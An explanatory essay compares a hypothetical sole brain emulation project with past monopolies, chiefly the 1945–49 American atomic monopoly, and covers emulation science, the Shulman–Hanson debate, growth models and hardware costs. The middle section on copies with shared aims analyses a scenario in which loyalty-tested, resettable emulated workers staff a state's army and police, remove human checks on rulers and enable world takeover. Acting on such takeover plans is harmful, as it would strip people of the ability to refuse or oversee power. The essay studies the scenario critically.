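# A sole brain emulation project compared with historical monopolies over decisive technologies

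## What would it mean for one project alone to hold brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's structure and internal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers have built partial models of worm and fly brains, but nobody is close to emulating a human one. A human emulation would be a worker stored as a computer file, so its owner could copy it, run the copies side by side and, with fast enough computers, run them faster than a biological brain. A sole emulation project is the only firm, state or consortium that can make and run human emulations. Some writers think such a project could come to dominate every rival.

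No sole brain emulation project exists to study, but there are a few past cases in which one holder alone had a powerful technology. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, intelligence services have kept codebreaking methods secret for years, and single states or companies have at times controlled a route into orbit. How much we can learn from these cases depends on what an emulation is, how near it is, and which part of it a project would hold alone.

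### Emulation, simulation and learning

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which can write in the diarist's voice but will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference affects the value of a copied worker, because employers pay skilled people largely to handle cases that nobody has written down.

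Building an emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording a living brain at work, with electrodes or with microscopes that detect light from proteins that glow when a neuron is active. The second is mapping the brain's wiring, the connectome. Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image every slice and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The third is writing a model in which each digital neuron follows equations, and adjusting the numbers in those equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.

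A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. In the worm *C. elegans*, a team led by Francesco Randi stimulated neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often took paths that the wiring map did not predict, because some signalling happens outside the synapses, the contact points that such a map records.

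A brain's synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use, and this plasticity is how an animal learns. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists what a "minimal brain emulation" needs: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing fine enough for single spikes. Plasticity is not on the list, so a model with fixed connections can qualify. But Max Schons, who led the project, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that any viable emulation must include wiring that changes with activity.

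The higher bar seems the right one for judging a monopoly, because an emulated engineer with frozen connections could not learn a new trade or run a project for months. The engineer would keep the skills they had on the day of the scan, but could hold a new fact only as long as ongoing brain activity carried it. That might still be enough for hour-long jobs, after which the owner could reset the copy and start again.

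### Where the work stands in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software included. One rich newcomer could outspend everyone else in a field this small, which makes a sole project more plausible than it sounds.

The worm C. elegans has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, no one has built a faithful emulation of it. The best integrated model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces the animal's zigzag crawl in a simulated body. A lack of data holds the work back. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons for minutes at a time, partly because the animal bends and twists too much for software to track each cell. One group trained neural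 networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity about 20 time steps ahead. Based on the scaling that Zanichelli and colleagues report, extending that to 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They fitted only one parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, most of them about feeding and grooming. This is a striking result for such a crude model, but Schons points out that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the tests and that the model did not fly, court or learn.

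In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no plasticity and cannot form a memory. The same article reports 91% "behavior accuracy" for the model. That number appears to come from Shiu's 2024 study, which tested predictions about circuits and did not include a body, so it is weak evidence about how well the embodied fly behaves. Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report. The newest map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, about 166,000 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented it in September, a year after its makers first released it.

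A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly, and no one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and people have checked only a small part of that reconstruction by hand. Modellers at the Allen Institute in Seattle have simulated one column of the mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons modelled in detail and 179,000 simpler ones around them.

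The equivalent sample from the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole. The original release contained 104 fully checked cells. A team at Fudan University in China has nonetheless run a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, some 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the model's wiring from brain scans about a million times too coarse to show a single cell, so the model has as many neurons as a human brain but isn't a copy of one.

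More money and more microscopes would bring a human wiring map much closer. Recording the brain's activity is harder. Light scatters in tissue, which limits cell-by-cell imaging to the outer millimetre or so, and electrodes record from at most a few thousand neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a full recording of a mammal's brain will not be possible for the foreseeable future. Researchers would instead have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They would first have to learn the rules for doing this in small animals, and Schons calls the approach speculative. No one knows how much of the brain's chemistry, such as hormones and the hundreds of signalling peptides, a model can safely leave out.

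News about "digital twins" of the brain can be mistaken for news about emulation. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Because such imaging averages over very many neurons at a time, the model will be a simulation in the sense above, however well it predicts.

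Schons guesses that a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could come in three to eight years and, if that succeeds, a first human one by the late 2040s. Schons also thinks the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also said human emulation was a few decades away, but it was describing the same team's work, so its estimate adds little independent support.

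Artificial intelligence is far ahead of brain emulation. Companies already sell AI systems that write software and carry out long pieces of skilled work, and they can run as many copies as their computers will hold. Emulation researchers are still trying to emulate a fly's brain accurately. AI may speed up their work, though Schons doubts it will do so by much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. If AI systems can do whatever an emulated person could do, and do it decades sooner, a monopoly over emulation will be worth little. It would matter much only if, for example, AI progress stalled, governments restricted it, or people came to want digital workers with recognisably human minds and values.

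### Four things a project could hold alone

"Having brain emulation" can mean at least four things, and a project could be alone in any one of them.

The earliest is a scanning method that can preserve, image and trace a whole human brain in enough detail for emulation. By itself, this produces a very large file but not a mind. The worm C. elegans shows how wide the gap can be between a wiring map and a working animal.

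The first working human emulation may be less useful than it sounds. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to build them. A generic emulation would not have any particular engineer's memories or training. Its owners would have to teach it, which they could do only if its connections could change, or wait until they could copy a specific person.

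A third milestone is the first emulation that costs less to run than a human worker costs to hire. An emulation as slow as the Fudan model would occupy a supercomputer for two to four months to do a day's work, so no employer would choose it over a person. The last milestone is a large population of emulations running at once, say a million. At that point the project is limited by how many chips and how much electricity it can get, no longer by neuroscience.

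A rival need not trail by the same amount at every stage. Suppose, with invented dates, that a rival is slow to develop scanning, then steals the leader's finished brain data, and happens to own more chips:

| Milestone | First project | Rival | Lead of the first project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning method | 2050 | 2054 | 4 years |
| First working human emulation | 2053 | 2055 | 2 years |
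| First emulation cheaper than a human worker | 2058 | 2058 | none |
| A million emulations running | 2061 | 2060 | the rival is 1 year ahead |

The length of a project's lead depends on which milestone is used to measure it. The same project can be four years ahead by one milestone, two years ahead by another, level by a third and a year behind by a fourth. The historical cases have the same problem. For example, a first atomic test is a different milestone from a stockpile large enough to decide a war.

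A *monopoly* here means sole possession of a working capability, from the holder's first success to the first rival's. In the table, the monopoly on working human emulations lasts from 2053 to 2055. A *lead* means how many years later a rival reaches a given milestone, and it can outlast the monopoly. If a chip shortage had kept the rival from reaching a million emulations until 2071, the monopoly would still have lasted two years, but the lead in population would have been ten.

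Neither word implies domination, for which Bostrom has two separate terms. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a set of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Either can occur without the other, since an actor might have the advantage and decline to use it, and states might set up a singleton by treaty. The owner of one slow emulation in 2053 would have a perfect monopoly but nothing like a decisive strategic advantage. If such an advantage comes at all, it probably comes with the third or fourth milestone, when the monopoly may already be over.

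### What older monopolies can and cannot show

For each historical case, we can ask how long the monopoly and the lead each lasted, what the holder did with the monopoly, and why the holder showed restraint or exploited the advantage fully.

The answers come from very few cases, which were not chosen at random. Atomic weapons, codebreaking and space launch are included because they are famous and well documented. Other cases would give different numbers. China kept silk-making to itself for many centuries. Britain launched the all-big-gun battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had ships of the same type in service about three years later.

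The selection of cases is also biased. It leaves out inventions that two rivals reached at almost the same time, because these never became monopolies, so the remaining leads are longer than a new technology would typically give. It also leaves out secret leads that were never revealed, which may be the longest. The cases are not independent either, since the same few governments, especially the American one, appear repeatedly, often during the Cold War.

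No holder of any of these technologies went on to rule the world. That is some evidence that monopolies rarely lead to domination, but it is weak evidence about emulation, because a bomb, a broken cipher and a rocket cannot do the work of a labour force or improve their own design. The average length of the lead in three such cases would also mean almost nothing. How holders lost their secrets, misjudged their rivals or found their advantage hard to use is a better guide, wherever an emulation project would face the same circumstances.

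## What could the first emulation project do that others could not?

An emulated engineer could help make emulation cheaper. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman disagreed on Hanson's blog about how much this would help the first project that had such engineers. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with comments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and the economist James Miller. The exchange started with Hanson's scenario, in which human emulation arrives without any other form of machine intelligence.

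### Copying engineers instead of hiring them

Shulman's argument starts from the point at which a project can run an emulation of one of its own engineers for less than an engineer's wage. By then, thousands of human employees have been reducing the cost and are still making progress, so further savings are probably possible. The project no longer has to recruit, because it can copy its best engineer, who already knows the design. If it needs an expert in a new field, it can train one copy at high speed and then duplicate that copy, so it pays for the training only once.

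The project can copy its emulated researchers, so their number depends on how much computing hardware it has rather than on how many experts exist. The copies look for ways to run an emulation on fewer chips. Each improvement lets the same hardware run more copies, which look for further improvements.

Shulman thought a government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm would have to be discreet, because the state would probably seize it. Its emulations could write music, books and games for sale online under another company's name. The firm could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms.

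### A model of the feedback

Shulman put the argument into one equation:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the stock of research, counted in researcher-years spent on improving emulation, and h is the project's hardware, which stays fixed in the short run. Each unit of hardware can run e emulated researchers, and e depends on s because research makes emulations more efficient. The equation sets the pace of research equal to the number of emulated researchers at work.

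Shulman did not specify e(s). A simple choice is e = c · s^a, where c is a constant and a measures how well research pays off. Doubling the stock of research raises efficiency by 41% if a is 0.5, doubles it if a is 1, and multiplies it by 2.8 if a is 1.5. Let s₀ be the stock at the start, and g the copies' initial yearly output as a fraction of that stock. Then, for any a other than 1,

s(t) = s₀ · [1 + (1 − a) · g · t]^(1/(1 − a))

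If a is 1, s grows exponentially at rate g. The table shows the case g = 1, in which the copies start at a pace that would match all earlier research within a year.

| a | First doubling of s | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to a hundredfold gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 198 years |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 4.6 years |
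| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | 1.6 years |

When a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but large gains take a very long time. When a is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. When a is above 1, they come faster and faster, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time (two years for a = 1.5). In reality, growth would continue until it met a limit that the model leaves out, such as the minimum hardware needed to emulate a brain.

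In this equation, ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but growth that was going to slow down still slows down. This differs from Shulman's claim that ten times more hardware than steady doubling requires would produce an immediate explosion of improvement. The faster timetable could still decide a race, because the leader would complete many more doublings during a rival's delay.

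Hardware would also grow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a project's hardware grew that fast and *a* was 0.5, its efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate. Its rivals could buy new chips too, so hardware growth would help the leader only if it got more chips than they did.

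Nobody has measured *a* for brain emulation. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a philosophy paper about self-improving AI, argues that forecasts of runaway growth rest on implausible assumptions, which counts against *a* staying at or above 1 for long. Hanson expected engineers to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily and then to struggle, so *a* would start high and fall. Yudkowsky doubted that even the early savings would be easy, because he thought they would require understanding the brain well enough to upgrade the emulations themselves. If the savings run out, a rival that reaches the same limit later will be as efficient as the leader.

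### Can money buy the same advantage?

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling the work of emulations would make a project rich, but anyone who is rich can pay for research. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the full price. Hanson replied that the leader's use of its own emulations would still have an opportunity cost, which is what they would earn in their best alternative use.

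Suppose a copy costs $80 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 an hour for its work. Using that copy for an hour of research costs the project $200 in lost income, the same amount a rival pays an equally skilled human for an hour. Hanson added that if buying from yourself were a great advantage, firms would merge into huge conglomerates, but in practice conglomerates tend to be inefficient.

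This reply works if the project can find customers for all its copies and its rivals can hire all the researchers they can afford, but neither seems likely at first. Hanson expected that winning over regulators and customers might take months or years, and until then research by an idle copy costs the project only $80 an hour. Experts are scarce, so even a rival with plenty of money would have to spend years training more.

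Rivals could get around the shortage by renting the leader's copies, if the leader allowed it. Shulman expected the leader to wait before selling the technology. While only the leader knows the cheap design, its research budget buys far more than anyone else's, and patents and copyrights would be too weak to protect the design once others had it.

Miller objected that a firm that could run emulations cheaply would gain no financial advantage from its higher earnings. If investors expected a rival that could not yet do so to make a profit eventually, they would lend it all the money it needed. Shulman answered that this depends on secure property rights and on courts that can enforce contracts. A firm that borrowed money and then grew too powerful for the courts would repay its lenders only if it chose to.

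Miller seems right that B could raise the money in normal times. But in Miller's example, B needs "lots of time and capital" to develop a cheap design, and lenders can supply only the capital. The leader's advantage would be the work its copies do while B catches up.

### Copies with shared aims

A large workforce is useful to its owner only if it does what the owner wants. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way to get millions of reliable workers from one person. Shulman used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

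The project would save an emulation's state when the person is rested and alert. It would start a new copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour, because people spend much of their time tired, bored or asleep.

Saved states would also help the project keep its copies loyal. The project could give copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect their software directly. All copies of one state start with the same motives, so tests on a few would reveal a good deal about the rest. A copy's loyalties might still change with experience, so the project would soon replace each one with a fresh copy of the tested state.

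Some people might agree to this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and someone who agrees might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death.

Shulman argued that a state could copy loyal people billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. A ruler today needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse an order. With loyal copies in every post, that check would largely disappear. A society of superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, even in a war that destroyed 90% of its members, since the survivors could make new copies once they had the hardware.

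In 2008 Hanson had doubted that copies would cooperate so well. Twins fight, and ideological movements split into factions. A project that wanted profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Hanson's later blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* added several costs:

- Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. A project that keeps returning to a single version gives up much of this learning.
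- Evolution has already made humans good at working in loyal teams. Pushing loyalty further would probably cost something else, such as mental agility.
- Shared values tend to hold small groups together better than large ones, and people with the same values can still coordinate badly.
- Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its life, including when it will end, before its owner makes the copy.

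Resetting an emulation to a saved state erases what it has learned since, which is a serious problem for Shulman's growth argument. A guard can start every shift from the same state, but a researcher needs to remember earlier results. Shulman proposed saving a new state after each stretch of learning. The project would then have to test the loyalty of each new state, so the method suits guards and clerks better than the engineers who are supposed to make emulation cheaper.

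Hanson expected owners to delete millions of copies whenever their skills went out of date. Shulman also argued that if owners could get whole lineages to accept this, a government could control its copies well enough to take over the world. Hanson replied that people in poor societies have accepted slavery and starvation without living under a totalitarian state. He added that owners could avoid revolts by milder means, such as introducing new versions slowly or promising old copies a cheap retirement at low speed.

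Getting copies to conquer other countries would be harder than getting them to leave a job quietly, so Shulman's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. But the owner would need many of the same tools for both, including tests of how a copy behaves in a simulated revolt.

### Like Britain or like the bomb?

Hanson thought firms and countries would adopt emulation because it was profitable, as they do other technologies that cut costs, and that it would be "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war". This is a fair description of emulation used for civilian work such as accounting. But the same project could also run emulated military officers or weapons designers, so the peaceful uses of emulation do not make it harmless. Shulman also expected emulated engineers to improve emulation itself, whereas an atomic bomb cannot help to design a better bomb.

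Hanson allowed that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. Britain had a great deal of power, but far from complete control. Around 1880 it made a little over a fifth of the world's manufactured goods, and by 1900 the United States made more than Britain. Other countries had bought British machines, hired British mechanics and borrowed British money. Shulman replied that a state run by loyal copies could dominate the world far more completely than any past empire.

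The comparison also depends on how fast the economy grows. The economics website Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's forecast that, after a transition like the earlier ones to farming and industry, the world economy might double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. If a leader's economy doubled every month, it would double twelve times during a one-year lead, growing by a factor of about 4,000. Britain was decades ahead in some industries, but its economy took decades to double.

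Growth would take time to reach that speed. If the new transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling every year about three years after the first clear signs of faster growth. At that rate, an economy one year ahead of a rival would be twice as large. Britain is thus a reasonable guide only to the early years of an emulation economy.

### What the hardware would allow

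Neither Shulman nor Hanson had good figures for the cost of running an emulation. An informal estimate posted online in 2026, for which an AI model did many of the calculations, provides some. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and storing their state would take roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses the emulation can leave out. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need the equivalent of roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Renting the central figure of 20,000 chips at $2 each per hour would cost $40,000 an hour.

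The estimated top speed is about five times that of a human. The model has to update every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time, and all the chips must exchange results before the next update. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At ten times human speed, each step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for those calculations. Shulman had imagined an emulation that studied for a hundred years in eight hours. At five times human speed, it could study for 40 hours in that time.

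At top speed, an hour of emulated thought costs $8,000, while an hour of a senior specialist's time costs about $200. Emulations would have to become 40 times cheaper before Shulman's argument could apply.

The number of researchers a project could run depends on its computing capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) projects 100 million H100-equivalents of AI computing worldwide by the end of 2027. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.) Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) imply about 44 million in July 2026, already more than *Compute Forecast* projected for the end of that year. A project with 1% of the total projected for 2027 would have one million. The table shows how many researchers that capacity could run at top speed as emulations become more efficient.

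| Efficiency | Copies at once | Researcher-years per year | Cost of an hour's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As estimated | 50 | 250 | $8,000 |
| 40 times better | 2,000 | 10,000 | $200 |
| 100 times better | 5,000 | 25,000 | $80 |

A million H100-equivalents cost $2 million an hour to rent. A rival could spend that money on 10,000 hours of work by human specialists. At the estimated efficiency, the leader would get only 250 hours of work from its emulations, so the rival would do 40 times as much research. If efficiency improved a hundredfold, the leader would get 25,000 hours, 2.5 times as many as the rival. The leader's advantage would be larger if the rival could not find enough specialists, which is likely in such a small field.

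The growth model gives a similar result. Suppose the field has put 10,000 researcher-years into emulation before the first copy runs. Fifty copies would add only 2.5% to that in their first year, and every time in the earlier table would be 40 times longer. Even with a = 1, the copies would need about 184 years to achieve a hundredfold gain alone. Most of the early progress would have to come from human researchers and cheaper chips, which supports Hanson's view.

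Hanson admitted, however, that the order of events matters. If scanning and modelling are ready well before computers are cheap enough, emulated workers will replace humans gradually. If one group makes the last modelling breakthrough when running costs are already far below wages, it could gain "enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit".

The first human emulation could quite possibly cost less than an employee from its first day. Dean estimates that owning one H100-equivalent cost $50,000 in 2023 and projects $15,000 for 2027. At that rate, costs would fall another fortyfold by about 2039, and Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s. Prices, especially for memory, may not keep falling that fast for so long.

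The number of copies also depends on the project's share of the world's chips, which may be more than 1%. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google had about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A project with 20% of Dean's projected total could run 1,000 copies at the estimated efficiency.

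The first project still could not run Shulman's "many millions of copies." The projected world total of 100 million H100-equivalents would run 5,000 emulations, or 500,000 after a hundredfold gain. Even after that gain, assigning one copy to watch each resident of a country of ten million would take 20 times as much hardware.

Two other factors would lower the number of researchers. Engineers must test the shortcuts they find, and each full test means running another emulation. Dean expects a leading AI company in 2027 to use about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. If an emulation project divided its hardware the same way, its 250 researcher-years would shrink to 15. AI companies would also compete for the chips, since the hardware for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

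Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their arithmetic speed and warns that they differ in memory. Memory limits an emulation more than arithmetic speed does, so the true number of copies could be well above or below these figures.

The result depends most on the combination of a and the amount of hardware. Suppose chips have become so cheap that the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years a year, enough to match all earlier research in the first year. Hanson doubted that a leader could be much more than a year ahead, so the gain after one year is a rough guide to the lead. Efficiency would rise 1.5-fold in that year if a is 0.5, 2.7-fold if a is 1, and 8-fold if a is 1.5. With ten times the hardware, it would rise sixfold if a is 0.5 and about 22,000-fold if a is 1, unless a physical limit stopped it first. If a is 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about ten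 weeks.

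## How long did the American atomic monopoly last, and why was its end misjudged?

How much a sole emulation project could gain depends on how long it stays alone. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of one country holding a powerful technology. The American monopoly began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, exploded a plutonium device in the Trinity test in New Mexico. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The monopoly lasted about 49 months, which was shorter than almost everyone in Washington had expected.

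### How Washington found out

For most of the monopoly, nobody in the United States was watching for a foreign test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, discovered this in 1947 and pressed the armed forces to start. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the experts doubted that a test could be detected. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the debris from a high explosion would be too thin and too fine to find. But Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist at a small company, Tracerlab, calculated that hot debris would clump into particles large enough to catch on a paper filter, and American tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved him right.

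The Air Force began daily sampling flights from Alaska in April 1949, about four months before the Soviet test. The detection system produced 111 false alarms, all from natural causes. Then, on 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter with four times the radioactivity needed to trigger an alert. Tracerlab's chemists separated the radioactive isotopes and used their rates of decay to work out when each had formed. If all of them had formed at the same moment, the source was an explosion. Tracerlab's date for the test was right to within an hour, and the mix of isotopes pointed to a plutonium bomb much like the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

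President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, saying that the development of atomic energy by other nations "was to be expected" (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949). Burr (2009), writing for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, thinks the announcement probably stunned Soviet leaders. They did not know that the United States could detect a test, and they had wanted to keep theirs secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own weapons work. The next Soviet test did not come until September 1951, so if the Americans had started sampling air and rain a year later, they might have missed the first test and gone on believing in their monopoly long after it had ended.

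### The forecasts

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that this was an easy question by the standards of technological forecasting. There was only one likely rival, and the forecasters' own government knew every detail of the technology. The forecasts were still poor:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Too late by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
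| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | About 10 years | 6 years |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 2 years |
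| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | No date given |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 3 to more than 20 years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1 to 4 years |

Gordin concludes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly, and so were further off. Groves knew, as very few others did, that the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's uranium supply. He had also seen how much construction the bomb required and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists, by contrast, had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them good enough to build a bomb in a few years.

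The physicists' closer forecasts don't mean that they understood the Soviet project better. Gordin notes that the obstacles Groves worried about, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. The physicists gave these obstacles too little weight, but their forecasts were closer because Stalin was willing to do almost anything to overcome them. The pattern also rests on only about a dozen forecasts and has exceptions. Compton and Oppenheimer were physicists too, and many of the CIA's analysts had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section.

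Gordin also concludes that "five years" meant different things to different people. It could mean the time until the Soviets understood how to make a bomb, had a working reactor, tested a weapon, built a stockpile or could hit American cities. Few forecasters said which they meant, so they seemed to agree when they didn't. The starting point also moved, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Both of the CIA's dates fit this pattern, since 1950 was five years after the first bombs and 1953 was five years after the estimate.

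Further analysis did not improve the American estimates. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them year by year. In October 1946, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it could come before 1953, and in July 1948 they named mid-1953 as the most probable date. They repeated that date five days before the Soviet test. Burr found that they gave it again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

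The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, a date the CIA had called only "remotely possible" in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

The Air Force may have made a better forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog post about Gordin's book on the subject, credits it with getting the date right. But Gordin thinks the Air Force's interests affected its forecast, because it would carry the bombs in any atomic war and an early Soviet bomb therefore made it more important. An interagency assessment from July 1949 in the Air Force's own files also gives mid-1953 as the date of the first Soviet bomb.

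Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, puts much of the blame for the misjudgement on how the government organised its intelligence work. During the war Groves ran a single team, which correctly concluded in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time. The government largely dismantled this system after the war, and analysts in several agencies, with very little information from the Soviet Union, guessed at Soviet progress from how long the American and German projects had taken.

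### The uranium chokepoint

Groves tried to prolong the monopoly by controlling uranium ore, the bomb's scarcest raw material. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to secure ore abroad, most of it from the Belgian Congo. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Groves's staff first went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, to find out where the world's ore was.

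Gordin writes that the trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but Groves made a narrower claim at the time. He reported in a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), that the trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of countries already producing uranium, but only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more if cost didn't matter. Russia and Argentina had the other 65%. Groves thought that Russia probably could not use its ore unless it completely disregarded the cost, and that nobody could control the whole world's supply.

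Stalin did disregard the cost. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet physicists searching Germany that year found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium.

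The ore they dug was poor. Steury reports that the Americans had ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets sometimes had to use ore with as little as 1–2%. If 100 tons of oxide could save a year, the shortage must have delayed the project considerably. It is hard to say by how much, because technical problems also caused delays, including a year-long shutdown of the first plutonium production reactor. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the Soviet test came two years behind schedule, though still years earlier than the Americans had expected.

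The chokepoint also misled its creators. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told Western intelligence that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. From these figures, analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

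That was far more than the known Soviet ore deposits could support. The analysts trusted their ore figures, which came from prewar geological surveys, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. When they learned in 1948 that Soviet reserves were larger than they had believed, they raised their forecast of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 but left their predicted date for the first bomb unchanged.

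### What the Soviets learned from the Americans

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. He also reported that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can set a bomb off too early. Soviet physicists could not have measured this because they had no plutonium. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reported that Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, had also passed on information about the bomb's design and had escaped historians' notice for 70 years.

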